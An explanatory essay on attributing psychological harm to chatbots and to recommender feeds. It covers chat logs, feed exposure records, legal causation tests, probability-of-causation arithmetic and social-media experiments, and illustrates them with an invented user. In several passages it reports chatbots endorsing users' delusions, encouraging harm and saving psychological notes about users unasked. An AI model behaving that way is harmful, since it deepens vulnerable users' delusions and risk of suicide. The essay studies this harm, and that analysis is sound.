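# Attributing harm to chatbots and to recommender feeds: individual transcripts and diffuse effects

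## What chat transcripts and feed logs record, and what attribution means

Users and families have blamed both chatbots and recommender feeds for psychological injuries, some of which ended in suicide. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, composes text in reply to a user's messages. A recommender feed, such as the stream of short videos on TikTok or Instagram, shows each user a personal selection of posts, most of which come from other people. Doctors, courts and researchers who investigate these injuries face the problem of attribution, which means determining whether the evidence ties an injury to the system.

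Chatbot cases come with an unusual kind of evidence. The company stores the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as text, and after an injury someone can read that text (the transcript, or chat log) from beginning to end. Out of this comes a claim about how the two technologies differ. In steps:

1. A chatbot composes its own replies, so no outside author wrote the words.
2. The log keeps each reply next to the message that prompted it, usually with a date.
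3. After an injury, a reader can therefore pick out particular replies and set them against what happened to the user.
4. A feed ranks posts that other people made, and a user may see hundreds in an evening.
5. The harm that feeds do is a small rise in risk across a great many users. It appears in totals, and nobody can prove it in any one person. This is diffuse harm.
6. So chatbot harm is traceable to an output and a person, and feed harm is not.

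If harms from chatbots are easier to trace than harms from recommender feeds, that raises a difficulty for a common worry in AI safety. The worry is that harms become more diffuse, more delayed and harder to attribute as systems become more agentic (roughly, as they pursue goals with less step-by-step instruction). A chatbot that converses with someone for months is arguably more agentic than a feed's ranking formula.

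Steps 1 and 2 are mostly right. The problems start at step 3, because a reply can come before an injury without causing it. Step 5 also confuses the size of an effect in one person with the existence of a record, and feeds keep records too.

Colin, an invented user, is 31 and lives alone. Through April and May he talks to a chatbot most nights and also scrolls a short-video app. On 20 May a hospital admits him because he has not slept for days and is convinced that his neighbours are listening through his phone. As far as his sister knows, he did not believe this in March. Once he recovers, he asks both companies for his data.

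### How a reply and a ranking come about

At 1:12 a.m. on 3 May, Colin asks the chatbot whether a clicking sound on his phone could mean someone is listening. The model predicts a likely next word, adds it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that the model generates new text this way and does not paste in stored passages.

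The prediction depends on Colin's question, the conversation so far, any notes the service has stored about him, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Several next words are usually plausible, and the choice among them is partly due to chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. If Colin is told that the clicking is a pattern worth taking seriously, his log records that reply but does not show how often the same model, on the same night, would have answered that old phones click.

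The video app selects and orders videos for Colin rather than writing anything for him. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes how this usually works for Instagram's short videos. The system gathers candidates from accounts the user follows and from accounts similar to those the user recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts these to about 100, and filters remove material that breaks Meta's rules. Other models then predict what the user will do with each video, and the system orders the videos by a relevance score.

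For the score itself there is a published formula from a different feed. X (2026), describing the code behind its "For You" feed, lists 15 actions that a model predicts for every post, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. An alarming post about phone tapping with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A football clip with a 20% chance of a like and 0.1% of a reply scores 0.21, so the alarming post ranks first. If the reply weight were 5, the alarming post would score 0.15 and rank below the clip. Somebody at the company chose the weight, and none of the 15 actions on the list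 is an estimate of how a post affects the viewer's state of mind.

### What the chat log holds and leaves out

ChatGPT users can download a file containing their chat history and other account data, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such files from 80 users and found that each message came with identifying numbers, a creation time and the name of the model. If Colin's chatbot offers a similar export, his sister can find the exchange of 3 May, word for word, and the 40 others that mention the neighbours.

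Chat logs from real cases are often incomplete or ambiguous. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some sent the official export, which names the model and dates each message. Others sent PDFs or word-processor files, which generally lack both details. For nearly half of the 19, the researchers could not tell which model had written the replies. Five of the logs held a single conversation. The official export stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for a fresh reply, so the researchers had to choose one branch to treat as the conversation. They also left out entries that the export marks as hidden, typically system and context messages, which users don't see but which can influence the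 chatbot's replies.

A reader may also miss the influence of stored memory. Some chatbots save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Dash and colleagues traced 2,050 such notes in their users' files. In 96% of cases they found no request from the user to save anything, and 52% of the notes contained psychological information, such as a fear or a belief. A full export can show a note being written, but a screenshot or printout of one chat usually will not. If Colin's chatbot saved "worries that neighbours monitor him" in April, that note could affect a conversation in May about his broadband bill. How much memory matters is uncertain. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) could not test its effect, but suggests that it may contribute to replies that reinforce delusions. The evidence is firmer for earlier messages within a conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock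 and colleagues (2026) found that models replied differently, and often worse, when they received more of the preceding conversation, so even a genuine excerpt can mislead if it omits earlier messages.

Some conversations no longer exist. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already de-identified. The company cannot restore a deleted chat for the user. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, although OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* explains that they can still draw on existing memories. If Colin had deleted three embarrassing conversations on 10 May, they would probably be gone by the time anyone looked for them.

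A log can also exist but be unavailable to the people who seek it. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI refused to give an estate the full chat logs.

A transcript includes life outside the chat only if the user types it in. The 19 logs mostly lacked diagnoses and medical outcomes. Colin's file may contain nothing about the night shifts he started in April, a change of medication, or his long quarrel with his neighbors.

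### What the feed log holds and leaves out

The feed's counterpart to a chat transcript is an exposure record, which logs what the feed showed a user, for how long, and how the user responded. European data-protection law gives users a right to a copy of their personal data. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the copies three platforms provide and found that their watch histories differ a great deal.

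| Platform | How far back the watch history goes | Link to the item | Title | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Life of the account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TikTok | About six months | Yes | No | No |
| Instagram | Two weeks at most | No | No | Yes |

The downloads from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all give the time of viewing, but not how long a user spends on the platform each day. Karnam and colleagues also ran automated accounts, logged what those accounts watched, and checked the downloads against their own logs. TikTok's files matched the logs, but Instagram's and YouTube's were missing data.

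If Colin's app were Instagram and he waited until 10 June to ask, the weeks before his admission would already have dropped out of the watch history. If it were TikTok, he would get a much fuller record. The field list in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) includes every video watched and when it began, along with likes, searches, comments and direct messages. It doesn't include how long each video was watched, as *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) points out, but researchers can often estimate this from the timing. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) did so for most videos and compared each estimate with the video's full length. These estimates are rough, because a long gap before the next video may mean that the viewer was still watching or had put the phone down.

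So Colin's file for the night of 3 May might list 212 videos, nine of them about phone surveillance, two of those liked, and one search for signs of a tapped phone. That is much more than step 5 suggests. But the file doesn't record what Colin thought of the nine videos. Searches and comments give some indication, but people watch most videos without writing anything. The chat log includes Colin's own messages, so a reader can see his suspicion become a conviction over five weeks. This record of the user's thinking may be a bigger advantage of transcripts than the fact that the chatbot wrote the replies.

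The companies also have more data than the downloads show. Meta's list of the signals used in its predictions includes the creators of videos a user watched for less than three seconds, and X's system loads a history of what it has already served to each user. The companies must therefore hold, at least for a while, more detailed viewing data than Karnam and colleagues found in the downloads. Some of the difference between chatbots and feeds is due to what each company keeps and discloses.

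### Three questions

Attribution involves three separate questions: who produced the output, whether the output caused the injury, and whether a design choice is to blame.

A transcript is most useful for showing who wrote what. Strangers made Colin's nine surveillance videos, but the company's model wrote the sentence about a pattern worth taking seriously. This matters in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from most claims that treat them as the publisher of third-party content. Whether the shield covers a chatbot depends on whether its output is third-party content or the provider's own, a question that Baughman (2026) puts to the courts in *Defamation by chatbot*. A reply that nobody outside the company wrote seems more naturally the provider's own. Some cases are mixed, however. Character.AI, the company in one of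 the first suits over a user's suicide, hosts both ready-made characters and characters that users create, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. One of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into conversation after conversation. The log identifies who typed what, but the user helped shape the later replies.

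Causation is harder to establish. It involves both general causation, which is whether a product can cause a given kind of injury, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's injury. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a guide for judges, assign epidemiology to the general question. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes the method as testing whether exposure is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs in a population. One transcript cannot show such an association, because one person has no comparison group.

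For specific causation, courts commonly ask whether the product was a but-for cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. California courts instead ask whether the product was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, though it need not have been the only cause. The two tests can give different results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the injury, because neither is a but-for cause but both can be substantial factors. Where population data exist, an epidemiologist may estimate the probability of causation, which is the chance that an exposed person's injury would not have occurred without the exposure.

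Colin's log shows that he mentioned the clicking before the chatbot mentioned listeners, and that the chatbot brought up his sister's loyalty before he did. It cannot show whether he would have been in hospital on 20 May without the chatbot. A long log can also help the defence. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that his full chat history shows risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot did not cause his death.

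The design question determines what a plaintiff can sue over. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product injured someone because of how the company designed it, rather than because of a fault in one unit. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Neither claim is well established for chatbots yet. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, which leaves it unclear whether strict product liability (liability without proof of carelessness) applies.

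US law encourages plaintiffs to sue over a feed's design rather than individual posts. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how courts have separated claims that Section 230 bars from claims about a platform's own design choices or failures to warn. Plaintiffs whose claims survive must still establish duty, injury and causation. Colin would therefore have little hope of successfully suing the app over the worst of the nine videos. He would have to base his claim on the ranking or the endless stream, which affected him gradually across thousands of videos. Feed harm looks diffuse partly because US law discourages plaintiffs from presenting it as the effect of a single post.

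Even a vivid transcript is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's design caused a bad reply. The bad reply in Colin's log might reflect training that rewarded agreement, a stored note, a weak safety filter, or chance variation in a model that usually answers sensibly. These causes call for different remedies and support different claims. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the company's internal records or has to run the same conversation many times on versions of the system with and without the suspected feature.

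## Causation in one person and causation in a population

Nobody can observe what would have happened to Colin in May if he had never opened the chatbot. For large groups, epidemiologists get around this problem by comparing people who used a product with similar people who did not. It is harder to use that comparison to determine whether the chatbot harmed Colin, and no amount of data can remove all of the difficulty.

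*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for doses up to 40 mg, though it might be arguable at 80 mg, and that neither of the two women in the test cases had established specific causation. Good data on similar women can tell a woman who is deciding whether to take the drug how likely diabetes is with and without it. A woman who took the drug and developed diabetes wants to know whether the drug caused it, and there is no further event to observe that would settle this.

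### From a relative risk to one person's chance

The usual calculation starts with the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of injury among people who used a product divided by the risk they would have had without it. Suppose a hypothetical feed has 1,000,000 users. Over a year, 200 of them would suffer a certain injury without the feed, and 220 do with it.

RR = 220 / 200 = 1.1

The feed has added 20 injuries. If someone picks one of the 220 injured users at random, the chance of picking one of the extra 20 is 20/220, or about 9%. More generally, for every injury that would have happened anyway there are RR injuries in total, and RR − 1 of them are extra. So:

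probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

In a US civil case, the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability that high only when RR is above 2, meaning that the product more than doubles the risk. For each of the 220 injured users, the probability that the feed caused the injury is 9%, so none of them can win, although the feed injured 20 of them. At an RR of 2.1, every injured user can win, including the nearly half who would have been injured anyway. Some scholars would have the company pay each of the 220 users 9% of their losses, so that the total roughly matches the losses the feed caused. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, reports that most courts have resisted this.

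Evidence about the individual can raise the probability that the exposure caused the injury. The National Academies' 2011 manual for judges describes a disease in which genes account for half of the background cases. An RR of 1.5 means 50 extra cases for every 100 background cases. A plaintiff without the genes can rule out 50 of the background cases, leaving even odds that the exposure caused the disease. This is much harder when the effect is weak. At an RR of 1.1, a feed user would have to rule out causes of more than 180 of every 200 background injuries to do better than even odds. Sanders and colleagues accept that a court might admit testimony based on an RR of 1.9, but not on one of 1.1 or 1.2.

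The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few people is large. Suppose all 20 extra injuries fall on a group of 10,000 susceptible users, who would otherwise have had 2 injuries. The group now has 22, so its RR is 11, and each injured member has a 91% chance of being one of the extra cases. The RR for the whole million is still 1.1. So the claim that nobody can prove that a feed harmed a particular person holds only while nobody can identify the susceptible group. An exposure record might help to identify it, if the susceptible users are the ones who watched a particular kind of video for hours.

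### Why 9% is a lower limit

The formula (RR − 1)/RR gives the probability of causation only if two assumptions hold, which Tian and Pearl (2013) state in *Probabilities of Causation*. Users and non-users must have the same risk apart from the product, which epidemiologists call no confounding, and the product must never protect anyone from the injury. If it sometimes does, the formula gives only the lowest value the probability can take.

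A separate problem is that an exposure can bring on a disease earlier than it would otherwise have occurred. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers who were near a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six cases and played no part in the other 18, so that it harmed 25% of the patients. Or it may have brought on all 24 cases five years early, including six that would otherwise have occurred after the 20 years ended. The totals would be the same, but the radiation would have harmed every patient. Greenland and Robins call the share of extra cases the excess fraction, and the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part the etiologic fraction. A researcher can calculate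 the excess fraction from the data, but needs to know how the disease develops to calculate the etiologic fraction, even with a larger study.

The feed's totals are open to the same range of explanations. In every row of this table, injuries rise from 200 to 220.

| What the feed did | Share of the 220 injured users whom it harmed |
|---|---|
| Injured 20 people and did not affect anyone else | 9% |
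| Injured 120 people and protected 100 others | 55% |
| Injured 20 people and brought the other 200 injuries forward within the year | 100% |

The 9% is a lower bound, and for an injury this rare the upper bound is 100%. The gap is wide even for strong effects. In an example from *The Probability of Causation* (2017), 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% recover without it. If a patient took aspirin and recovered, the probability that aspirin caused the recovery is between 60% and 100%.

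Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that treating the excess fraction as the probability of causation is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that it has entered precedents and legislation. In court the error hurts plaintiffs. An RR below 2 doesn't show that the product probably didn't harm the plaintiff. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that an RR below 2 has no bearing by itself on whether causation is more likely than not. The feed's users lose because they have the burden of proof and their evidence doesn't settle whether the feed probably harmed them.

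Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved a single formula for the narrowest range that experimental and observational data can support for a probability of causation, with any number of levels of exposure and outcome. Better statistics will not narrow that range further without additional information. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can narrow it. A transcript might supply some of this information, since it records part of what happened between the exposure and the injury.

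### What a transcript adds

Suppose a chatbot has the same totals as the feed, 1,000,000 users and a rise from 200 injuries to 220, and for now that it protects nobody and brings no injury forward. Before anyone reads a log, the odds that the chatbot caused a given injury are 20 to 200, or 0.1. The log may contain encouragement, meaning replies that endorse a delusion or urge the user towards harm. How much this should change the odds depends on how often encouragement appears in the logs of people the chatbot injured, compared with the logs of people whose injuries had other causes.

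Say it appears in 60% of the injuries that the chatbot caused and in 3% of the others. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

0.1 × (60 / 3) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, which is enough to win. Counting people gives the same answer. Encouragement appears in the logs of 12 of the 20 users whom the chatbot injured and 6 of the 200 whose injuries had other causes. The chatbot therefore injured 12 of the 18 people whose logs contain encouragement, or 67%.

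If encouragement instead appears in 15% of the 200 injuries with other causes, then 30 of those people have it in their logs. The chatbot injured 12 of the 42 people whose logs contain encouragement, or 29%, and the plaintiff loses. The break-even point is 6%. Colin's sister can't tell from his log whether the true figure is above or below 6%, because the log would read the same either way.

Without the chatbot's effect, 6 of the users who received encouragement would have been injured instead of 18, so the relative risk in that group is 18/6, or 3, and (3 − 1)/3 again gives 67%. With the 15% figure, the relative risk is 42/30, or 1.4, and the formula gives 29%. The transcript narrows Colin's comparison group from everyone who used the chatbot to the users it encouraged, among whom the relative risk may be much higher. He still needs a relative risk for that smaller group. A detailed exposure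 record could similarly narrow a feed user's group from everyone who used the app to everyone who watched 40 videos about phone surveillance in a week.

To estimate the 3% or the 15%, researchers would need a comparison group. This could be injured users whose injury clearly had nothing to do with the chatbot, for instance because their illness began before they opened an account, or users who wrote much the same things and came to no harm. Neither group can be found in a single transcript or in a collection of transcripts from people who say a chatbot hurt them. Ordinary uninjured users would be a poor comparison because most of them ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets and express no delusion for the model to endorse. The rate of encouragement among them would be close to zero, so almost any log would look like strong evidence against the chatbot. For Colin, the useful comparison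 is with other people who asked at one in the morning whether a clicking phone meant that someone was listening, and who were well a month later.

The 60% is no easier to estimate, since nobody can identify and count the injuries that the chatbot caused. Dawid and Musio point out that people normally use Bayes' theorem to infer whether an unknown event happened, such as whether a patient with diabetes took a certain drug. Even a confident answer would not establish whether the drug caused the diabetes. In Colin's case, nobody doubts that he used the chatbot or that he fell ill. The percentages in the calculation are already estimates about causes, so the answer is only as reliable as those estimates.

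The starting odds matter just as much. If the chatbot added 2 injuries to the 200 instead of 20, the odds start at 0.01, and the same log, with the more favourable 3%, raises them to 0.2, a probability of 17%. People reading a vivid log can easily forget the starting odds, which nobody has measured well for chatbots.

Sometimes individual evidence is so strong that the starting odds hardly matter. Sanders and colleagues give the example of a person with two healthy legs who comes out of a car crash with a broken one. The injury follows at once, and nothing else plausibly explains it. They add that specific causation usually becomes a problem when a long time passes between exposure and injury, as it did over Colin's five weeks. Lawyers also speak of signature diseases, which occur only after exposure to one agent. The standard example is asbestosis, from asbestos. Such diseases are rare,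 and even the standard lists are open to dispute. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) objects that the manual's other example, a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES, was known before doctors gave DES to pregnant women.

Psychosis and suicide have many causes, and neither outcome reveals which cause produced it. The content of a delusion might come closer to doing so. If Colin told his doctors about a surveillance programme whose name the chatbot had made up, an investigator could trace the name to the chat log. That would be good evidence that the chatbot had shaped what he believed, but he might still have become ill that month without the chatbot, with a delusion about his neighbours instead.

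### People at risk seek out these conversations

The calculations so far assume that users and non-users start with the same risk, which is probably false. Someone who is sleeping badly, frightened and alone has more reason than most people to talk to a chatbot at one in the morning, and is more likely to end up in hospital with or without the chatbot. Dawid and Musio describe the same problem with medicines. A person's wish for a treatment may reflect their health, so comparing people who took it with people who didn't can mix the effect of the treatment with existing differences in health.

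A hypothetical study in the National Academies' 2011 manual shows how a relative risk can mislead. Emphysema develops in 6.9% of drinkers and 3.4% of non-drinkers, a relative risk of 2. But drinkers smoke more. Among smokers the rate is 8.1% whether or not they drink, and among non-smokers it is about 2% either way. Drinking has no effect on emphysema in this example, but a court that relied on the first comparison would have put the chance that drinking caused a drinker's emphysema at about 50%.

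Suppose that heavy night-time users of a chatbot have 30 injuries per 100,000 people and light users have 10. The relative risk (RR) is 3, so the formula (RR − 1)/RR attributes 67% of the heavy users' injuries to the chatbot. But if 27 of the 30 injuries would have happened anyway, because of whatever was keeping those users awake, the chatbot caused only 3, or 10%. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, but it requires an estimate of how many injuries there would be if nobody used the product. The surest way to get that estimate is an experiment, but no ethics board would let researchers assign frightened people to a chatbot that agrees with their fears. The National Academies' 2025 edition gives this ethical constraint as the reason why most epidemiological studies of harm only observe people.

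Self-selection also distorts the reading of transcripts. People who are already delusional give the model more to agree with, so encouragement will be fairly common in the logs of people who were going to fall ill regardless. This pushes the comparison figure from 3% towards 15%. The calculation requires the rate of risky exchanges among people who were already in trouble, not the rate among users in general, which the chat-log studies address.

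A dated log helps somewhat because it shows the order of events. If Colin's first messages in April were calm and his suspicions appeared only after weeks of conversation, that counts against the idea that illness drove him to the chatbot. But he mentioned the clicking before the chatbot mentioned listeners, so both explanations remain open. An exposure record has the same weakness and offers less evidence to resolve it. A feed selects videos based on what a user lingers on, so nine surveillance videos in one evening may reflect a suspicion the user already had.

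### When several causes are each enough

Suppose that Colin's night shifts and the chatbot would each have put him in hospital on 20 May without the other. Neither passes the but-for test, so by that test his illness has no cause. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. In a starker case from Greenland and Robins, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. He would have died anyway, but nobody doubts that the machine gun killed him.

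The result is different if Colin would have stayed well with only the night shifts or only the chatbot, and fell ill because he had both. Each is then a but-for cause of the whole illness, so probabilities of causation can add up to more than 100%. Sanders and colleagues discuss lung cancer, where smoking multiplies the risk by about 10, asbestos by about 5, and the two together by as much as 50. Of every 50 cancers among people exposed to both, 1 would have happened anyway, 9 are due to smoking alone, 4 to asbestos alone, and 36 to the combination. Without the smoking, 45 of the 50 would not have occurred, and without the asbestos, 40 would not have. The probability of causation is therefore 90% for smoking and 80% for asbestos.

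Long-standing risk factors, such as the history of illness that OpenAI cites in its defence in the Raine case, may mean that the injury would have happened without the chatbot. They may also mean that the person was unusually easy to harm, in which case they are part of how the chatbot caused the injury. The same chat history can fit both readings. Deciding how much weight to give these risk factors requires knowing how people who have them fare when they do not use a chatbot.

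### Injuries that never happened

If a conversation with a chatbot talks someone out of suicide, nobody files a complaint, the log stays in the user's account, and usually nobody can be sure that the conversation prevented a suicide. The transcripts that reach journalists, lawyers and researchers come overwhelmingly from cases that went wrong. They are evidence of gross harm, which is the injuries a product causes, but they give almost no information about its net effect, which is the injuries it causes minus the ones it prevents.

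A chatbot can reduce the total number of injuries in a population and still cause some of them. Suppose a chatbot's million users would have had 200 injuries without it. It prevents 80 of those and causes 60 new ones, so the total falls to 180 and the relative risk is 0.9. A population study would correctly find that the chatbot is protective, yet the chatbot caused 60 of the 180 injuries, or one in three. Before anyone reads an injured user's log, the odds that the chatbot caused the injury are therefore 60 to 120. If encouragement appears in 60% of logs when the chatbot caused the injury and 3% when it did not, as before, finding it in the log raises those odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

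Comparisons between chatbots and feeds often overlook the difference between gross and net harm. Much of the case against chatbots relies on transcripts, which show gross harm, while the measured effects of feeds are mostly averages, in which any benefits have already offset some of the harm. A feed with a tiny average effect might have hurt many people and helped nearly as many others. Part of the apparent contrast between concentrated chatbot harm and diffuse feed harm may come from comparing gross harm with net harm.

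A company could reasonably argue against a ban on the grounds that its product prevents more injuries than it causes, but that is a poor answer to one of the 60. A surgeon who saves nine patients and carelessly injures a tenth still owes the tenth compensation. Greenland and Robins make a related distinction. The excess fraction suits many planning and policy questions, which concern how many cases there will be, while compensation may depend on whether the exposure harmed a particular person.

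The company has a better argument when the help and the harm have the same source. If the chatbot's tendency to keep talking to desperate people both prevents the 80 injuries and causes the 60, removing it would leave users worse off overall, and it is harder to say that the company did wrong by keeping it. But suppose a filter would have stopped 50 of the 60 harmful conversations and also 5 of the 80 helpful ones. Total injuries would have fallen from 180 to 135. A company that knew this and left the filter out has wronged the people the filter would have protected, even though its product prevented more injuries than it caused.

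## Studies of feeds: experiments, surveys and exposure records

Researchers have tested feeds in randomised experiments with tens of thousands of people, mostly for effects on mood and political attitudes. Injuries like Colin's are too rare for these experiments to detect. The largest experiment on leaving social media followed 35,442 people for six weeks. If 200 users in a million suffer such an injury each year, fewer than one case would be expected in that group over that time. Harm from feeds looks diffuse partly because the experiments measure things that everyone has to some degree.

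### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for the first week only, so everyone knew the study was about leaving the platform. At the start and the end, participants rated how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the three ratings into an index.

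Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ from one another). This would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 SD, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average.

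These figures don't measure the effect of social media as a whole, because the experiment compares Instagram with whatever replaced it, including other social media. Phone tracking showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time in other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. Participants also left while most of their friends stayed, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part.

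A different problem with asking people to cut back on all their apps is that most of them don't. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues ran with more than 870 young adults. They asked some participants to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and those participants' mental health did not improve. But in the first three experiments, people who had been spending nearly three hours a day cut that by only 12 to 29 minutes. Because use fell so little, the experiments are weak evidence about how the apps affect young adults, though they are good evidence that telling young adults to cut back doesn't help them.

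### Changing the order of posts

People who leave a platform lose their friends' news as well as the ranking formula, so to isolate the formula, researchers can change only the order of the posts. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a test of this kind during the same 2020 election. Consenting users of Facebook and Instagram saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

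A later experiment suggests one reason why. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on policy and current events, while those who switched the other way did not move. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped, so they continued to see those accounts' posts. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

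This asymmetry matters for causation because the but-for test concerns a person who never used the feed, while an experiment that takes the feed away measures what happens when someone stops. If the effects outlast the exposure, such an experiment can miss harm that the feed caused. The deactivation study may understate the harm to mood for this reason, although nobody has shown that effects on mood persist as a list of followed accounts does.

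In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked X feeds by content, using a browser extension that 1,256 participants installed. The extension intercepted each feed as it loaded, and a language model scored the political posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among people who saw more, each relative to a control group. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility.

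People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by about 5 points out of 100, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. A person harmed by a ranking may therefore not know that it changed anything, whereas a chatbot user can at least reread the reply.

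### What an average can hide

An average gain of 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook could arise in very different ways. Everyone might gain 0.06 SD, in which case the harm from Facebook is spread thinly over all users. Or 6% of users might gain a full standard deviation, more than three times the benefit of an average psychological treatment, while the rest gain nothing. Or 20% might gain a full standard deviation while 14% lose one because they miss their friends.

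Even a small change in everyone's wellbeing can move some people across a threshold for depression. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) uses a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, the average gain Haidt and Rausch take from trials of cutting back, only 5.0% would. With the Facebook figure of 0.06 SD, 6.8% would. An increase from 6.8% to 7.7% is a relative risk of about 1.1, the same as for the invented feed. In this calculation, every extra case is a person already close to the threshold who would have stayed above it without the feed, even though the feed changed their wellbeing very little.

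Researchers usually start by splitting the sample to find out whether the harm is more concentrated than this. Allcott and colleagues found that women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram. Every other group gained less than half as much, and chance could explain those results. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users did. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062). The figure for young women is also still an average across that group. Splitting the sample works only for traits that somebody recorded, and no survey identified people who work nights and suspect their neighbours.

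The spread of the scores also offers a clue to whether everyone gained equally. If they did, the spread should be the same among the people who left and the people who stayed. If only 6% gained, each by a full standard deviation, the spread among the leavers would grow by about 3%, provided that those 6% started out no happier or unhappier than the rest. A change that small is hard to detect, and the spread could even shrink if the people who benefited started with the lowest scores. Even a detectable change would not show which people benefited.

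To learn how a feed affects one person, a researcher can take it away and give it back several times in random order, then compare the weeks. This works for mood and sleep, which can recover, but can't be used to study a first psychotic episode or a suicide. A single before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to leave social media for a week, and their depression scores fell by about a quarter on average. John Torous, a co-author, told a reporter that "the variance was just so tremendous", according to Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025). Some participants felt much better and others noticed little change. But moods vary from week to week anyway, and without a randomised comparison group nobody can tell how much of that variation came from the break.

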